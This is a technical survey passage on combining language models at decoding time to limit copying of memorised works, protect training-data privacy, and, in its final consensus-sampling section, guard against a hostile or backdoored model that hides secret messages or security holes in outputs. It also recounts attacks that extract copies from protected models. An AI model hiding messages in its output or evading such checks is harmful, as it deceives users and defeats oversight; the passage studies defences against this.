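DExperts defines its distribution token by token, so it isn't approximating a string-level one. The original form of contrastive decoding has a string-level score because it never renormalises, and so does shallow fusion in translation. Leaving out the normalising constant Z makes beam search rank partial texts by the string-level product.

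The difference between working token by token and over whole texts matters even for a single model when the user lowers the temperature. Setting τ = 0.5 squares each next-token probability, which differs from squaring the probabilities of whole texts. For example, if token A has a probability of 0.6 and ten equally likely continuations, while token B has a probability of 0.4 and only one continuation, sampling at τ = 0.5 chooses A 69% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts instead gives B 82%, because B's single text has a probability of 0.4 and each of A's has only 0.06. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposed sampling from this whole-text version to improve reasoning. *Power-SMC* (2026) approximates it with particles, but *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that such samplers do not reach the target distribution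 accurately with realistic amounts of computation.

Ordinary speculative decoding avoids the problem because its target is a single model, whose next-token probabilities already multiply to its probability for the whole text. If the target is a combination of models, speculative decoding reproduces the token-level combination exactly, so the result still deviates from the string-level one. Dekoninck and colleagues used speculative decoding to sample faster from formulas that combine models, checking a drafted token against one term after another. For one formula with four terms, this cut the number of model runs per token from 4 to 1.44 and the time from 97 to 46 milliseconds.

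## Agreement between models as protection against copying and harm

The minimum rule weights each text by the lowest probability any of the models assigns it. This helps when one of several models may have memorised a copyrighted book, or may produce output with something harmful hidden in it, and nobody knows which model it is. Any model without the same fault can then keep the copied or harmful text out by assigning it a low probability.

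### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a model with a "safe" one that never had access to a given work. In the strict form of their definition, a model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every text y and every copyrighted work C in the training data,

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x),

where safe_C is a model trained without C. Such a model could reproduce a page of C only by chance, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially with the length of the passage. If k is small, copying is almost as unlikely under p.

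Training a separate safe model for every work would be far too expensive. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data into two parts with no work in both, and train a model on each, q₁ and q₂. At least one of the two has then never seen any given work. The combined model is

p(y | x) = min(q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)) / Z(x).

The minimum never exceeds either probability, so p(y | x) is at most qᵢ(y | x) / Z(x) for both models. Z(x) is the sum of the minima over all texts, which equals one minus the total variation distance TV, like the acceptance rate in speculative decoding. Therefore

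p(y | x) ≤ qᵢ(y | x) / (1 − TV).

If the total variation distance (TV) between the two models is 0.2, the combined model is at most 1.25 times as likely to produce any given text as the model that never saw the work. The same factor applies to any set of texts, so the bound covers close paraphrases as well as exact copies, however a court defines copying.

Suppose each of two models recites a different memorised work half the time and otherwise writes from a distribution that both share. The total variation distance (TV) between them is then 0.5. Taking the minimum of the two models' probabilities for each output removes both works, and renormalising doubles the remaining probabilities. The combined model therefore follows the shared distribution exactly and never recites either work.

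Vyas and colleagues also describe a version that filters a third model, trained on all the data. It keeps a sample only if that model gives it at most 2^k times the probability that each of q₁ and q₂ does. They tested this on small photographs, with copies of two extra images making up about 2% of the training set. The filter rejected 3.5% of the generated images, and none of 2,000 samples from the filtered model was a copy. The guaranteed k was 501 bits, but an average image in this collection takes about 7,680 bits to describe, so the bound makes an exact copy extremely unlikely.

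The split is difficult in practice because copies and long quotations of a popular work appear in many places. If up to m training documents contain a work, the method needs m + 1 models.

### CP-Fuse: keeping track of the text so far

Nobody can compute Z over all possible texts, so Vyas and colleagues combined two models at every token in their language experiment. This slightly improved prediction, but they did not measure copying in that experiment, and renormalising at every token greatly weakens the protection. Suppose q₁ has memorised a novel and gives its next word a probability of 0.99, while q₂ gives that word 0.1. The minimum is 0.1 for this word and at most 0.01 for all others together, so renormalising gives the word a probability of at least about 91%. Over 20 such words, the combined model reproduces the passage with a probability of at least about 15%, although q₂ alone would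 do so with a probability of 10⁻²⁰.

CP-Fuse, from Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, corrects for this by taking the earlier tokens into account. For each model i, it considers the quantity

D(p*‖qᵢ) + log [p(text so far) / qᵢ(text so far)],

and chooses the next-token distribution p* that makes the larger of the two quantities as small as possible. The solution is a product, q₁^a × q₂^b / Z, and the program searches a grid for the two exponents at every token. If the text so far is much more probable under q₁, the quantity for q₂ is the larger one, and the weight shifts to q₂. Abad and colleagues prove that the program then either makes the text's expected log-probability equal under both models or follows q₂ alone. A passage that only one model has memorised therefore soon breaks off.

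To provoke copying, they trained each 7-billion-parameter model for 50 passes over 3,000 examples. The first three columns give the average length in characters of exact matches with one half of the data, among the worst 5% of outputs. The last two columns show quality on new prompts.

| Method | Code | Maths abstracts | Stories | Programming problems solved | Story fluency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
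| Model trained on this half | 1,470 | 1,398 | 1,316 | 43% | 2.17 |
| Model trained on the other half | 43 | 42 | 26 | 42% | 2.16 |
| MemFree | 165 | 111 | 64 | 32% | 1.70 |
| Token-level geometric mean | 273 | 342 | 37 | 45% | 2.15 |
| CP-Fuse | 70 | 56 | 28 | 47% | 2.17 |

CP-Fuse copied only slightly more than a model that had never seen the examples, with no loss of quality. MemFree, a filter that blocks 10-grams from the training data, often avoided an exact match only by adding a space or a spelling mistake, which can break a program. The experiment placed each example in only one half of the training data, so it didn't test what happens when examples appear in both halves.

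*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) avoids the split by using a small model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text as the safe model. At each token, the method considers only distributions whose KL divergence from the safe model stays within a budget, and picks the one closest to the distribution of a stronger, "risky" model. The result is again a weighted geometric mean. KL divergences add up along a text, so a limit on their sum gives a guarantee for the whole text. The method saves unused budget for later tokens, and starts with a smaller budget if the risky model seems to have memorised the prompt.

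He and colleagues paired a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters with Llama 3.1 70B and tested copying on 16 copyrighted novels. They compared settings that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the two models. At best, anchored decoding scored 4.02 out of 5 for fluency, and 53% of the claims in its biographies were correct. CP-Fuse scored 3.21 and 20%, and the safe model alone scored 3.0 and 9%. The comparison put CP-Fuse at a disadvantage because Abad and colleagues designed it for two equally capable models. Anchored decoding took only about 1.1 times as long as running the large model normally. Its guarantee is weaker than the strict definition because it limits KL divergence, which is an average, so a rare copied passage can exceed the limit.

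### How users can still obtain copies

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that users can get exact copies from models that satisfy near access-freeness. Copyright protects the wording of a work but not its ideas. In the paper's first construction, training builds a table that links the ideas of each work to its full text. When a user enters only the ideas, the model trained on the work outputs it with certainty. The other model gives that text a tiny probability, and the minimum of the two models' probabilities is zero for every other text. Dividing by Z therefore makes the combined model output the work with certainty too. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the minimum rule doesn't guarantee the same k for every prompt. Here TV is almost 1, so the bound allows an enormous factor.

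The second construction uses a fixed k but many prompts. The safe model outputs k random bits, and another model answers prompt i with the k bits of its training data that start at position i. Each answer is 2^k times as likely as under the safe model, which the definition allows, but a user can still extract the entire dataset piece by piece.

Cohen built these models to test the definition, so they don't show that ordinary training produces such behaviour. Cohen also reviews more practical evidence from VA3, an attack on image generators. The attack submits a prompt repeatedly and keeps the image most similar to the target. This raised the success rate from 0.40% to 13.64% with the target's original caption, and from 8.52% to 77.36% with optimised prompts. The attackers tested a variant of the filter that fixes the share of accepted samples instead of k, so the original theorem doesn't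 directly apply.

Vyas and colleagues had considered a related case, in which the user pastes the protected text into the prompt and even the safe model would copy it. They compared this to pasting text into a word processor. The comparison doesn't cover Cohen's cases, where the user knows none of the wording. Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may be useful in many natural settings, but agrees with legal scholars that it fails as a legal defence, because someone who copied a work is still liable even if they would otherwise have copied the same text from elsewhere.

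Cohen's alternative compares a user's whole interaction with what would have happened if the model had never seen the work. Differentially private training, explained below, meets this standard if no work's protected content appears in more than one training item. But the bound is loose because it multiplies the user's own risk of accidental copying by about e^ε times the number of works. For 200,000 works and a privacy parameter ε of 5, that factor is about 30 million.

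### Private prediction by mixing

Differential privacy requires that adding or removing a piece of training data hardly changes the probabilities of a system's outputs. The standard method, DP-SGD, adds noise during training, which protects the model's parameters as well. If users see only the generated text, it is enough to protect each prediction. PMixED, from Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024), in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, does this with an average:

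1. Split the private data into N separate parts and fine-tune a copy of a public model on each.
2. At every token, choose a random subset of these models.
3. Mix each chosen model's distribution pᵢ with the public model's p₀ to get λᵢpᵢ + (1 − λᵢ)p₀. Use the largest λᵢ that keeps the mixture within a fixed divergence of p₀.
4. Average the mixtures and sample the token.

A plain average would not protect privacy. If one model had memorised a patient's name, its probability for that name would enter the average with a weight of 1/N, even if every other model gave the name almost no probability. Step 3 limits how far each model can depart from the public one, and averaging then reduces the effect of any remaining difference.

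Flemings and colleagues measure the change with the Rényi divergence of order α,

D_α(P‖Q) = log [Σ Q(v) × (P(v) / Q(v))^α] / (α − 1).

For every model, the divergence between the average with that model and the average without it must be at most ε/T in both directions, where T is the number of tokens to generate and ε is the total privacy budget. These divergences add up over the tokens, so the whole output stays within ε. With more models, each one has less weight in the average and can differ more from the public model.

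In PMixED's main test, adding privacy removed about half the benefit of fine-tuning. With 80 GPT-2 models, a differential privacy budget of 8 and a limit of 1,024 tokens, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 31.95, compared with 38.63 for the public model and 25.11 for a model fine-tuned without privacy. DP-SGD's perplexity was about one point higher than PMixED's. The budget runs out once the system reaches its token limit, and raising that limit to 8,192 increased perplexity by 1.6 points. The privacy proof requires ordinary sampling, so it doesn't cover greedy decoding or truncation.

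*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) tested PMixED over longer outputs against a method that adds noise only where models disagree. This method trains 128 small adapters on overlapping halves of the data and has them vote on each token. With greedy votes, all 128 agreed at 83% of positions. Under the same limit on how well an attacker could guess whether a record was in the training data, the voting method kept 98% of the improvement available without privacy, even after a million tokens. PMixED kept at most 56%, and only 1 to 3% at a million tokens. The voting method's guarantee assumes a known distribution over possible training sets, whereas differential privacy covers the worst case. *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024) extends PMixED so that suitable queries use less of the privacy budget, but the total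 privacy loss then depends on what users ask.

Private prediction does not prevent copying. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani made half of their models memorise a planted string. At one setting, the noise kept an attacker from learning anything measurable about whether the model in use had memorised the string, but the system still output it at essentially the same rate.

### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, address harms that nobody can find by inspecting the output. A model can hide a secret message in an image, or a security hole in a program, in ways that are provably undetectable from the result alone. But a model that hides a message gives its own output a much higher probability than other models do. Their algorithm takes k models, a number s of models assumed to be safe, and a maximum number of rounds R:

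1. Pick one of the k models at random and let it write a complete response y.
2. Compute the probability that each model gives to y, and sort these probabilities.
3. Return y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all k.
4. Otherwise start again. After R failed rounds, abstain, which means giving no answer.

With three models and s = 2, the program accepts a response with probability 3/4 if the models give it probabilities of 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰, 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁻⁴⁰. If one model gives a response probability 10⁻³⁰ because it contains a hidden message, and the other two give it 10⁻⁴⁰, the program accepts it with probability of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. With s = 1, the accepted responses follow the minimum rule. With s = k, the program accepts every response, so its output follows the average of the models' distributions.

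In each round, the probability of returning y is the average of all k values times the ratio in step 3, which leaves the average of the s smallest. That is at most the average over any s models, including the safest ones. Over R rounds, therefore,

P(unsafe response) ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models).

If two of three models each have a risk of one in a million and R is 10, the combined risk is at most one in 100,000, even if the third model always produces unsafe output. Nobody has to know which models are safe or define what counts as unsafe. A hostile model can also leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits per response, about 3.5 bits for R = 10.

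Abstaining also solves the problem in Cohen's first construction. With s = 1, the chance of outputting the copied work is at most R times its probability under the model that never saw it, so the program would almost always abstain. The second construction remains a problem because the guarantee covers one prompt at a time, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that leaks can accumulate over repeated calls.

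The program abstains less often when the safe models overlap more. For two safe models, the overlap is one minus their total variation distance. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 0.2, the program abstains with probability at most 0.9^R, which is 35% for R = 10 and 10% for R = 22. Raising R makes answers more frequent but weakens the risk bound in proportion. The abstention estimate requires a majority of safe models. If they are a minority, the risk bound still holds, but the other models can cause the program to abstain.

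The guarantee is useful only if the models fail independently. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models, but many prompts that bypass safety training already work on models from different developers.

Low overlap is the more serious obstacle for long texts. Suppose two safe models give three possible tokens probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) at every position. The models overlap by 0.8 on a single token, but by at most 0.11 on texts of 100 tokens and 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ on texts of 1,000. The program would then abstain almost every time, even though both models are safe. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap for yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified answers such as chemical formulas.

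An experiment tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts, using two ordinary sources and one that hid a credit card number in every image. Averaging the three sources would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and it abstained on 37% of the prompts with R = 1 and on none with R = 4. With so few prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could be as high as 12%. The two ordinary sources were also the same model, so the experiment didn't test the assumption most likely to fail, which is that the safe sources overlap enough.

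A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), records the acceptance probabilities after failed rounds and uses them to identify and exclude models that seem unsafe for a task. A harmless model with unusual training data could look similar by this measure, since it would also often disagree with the others.
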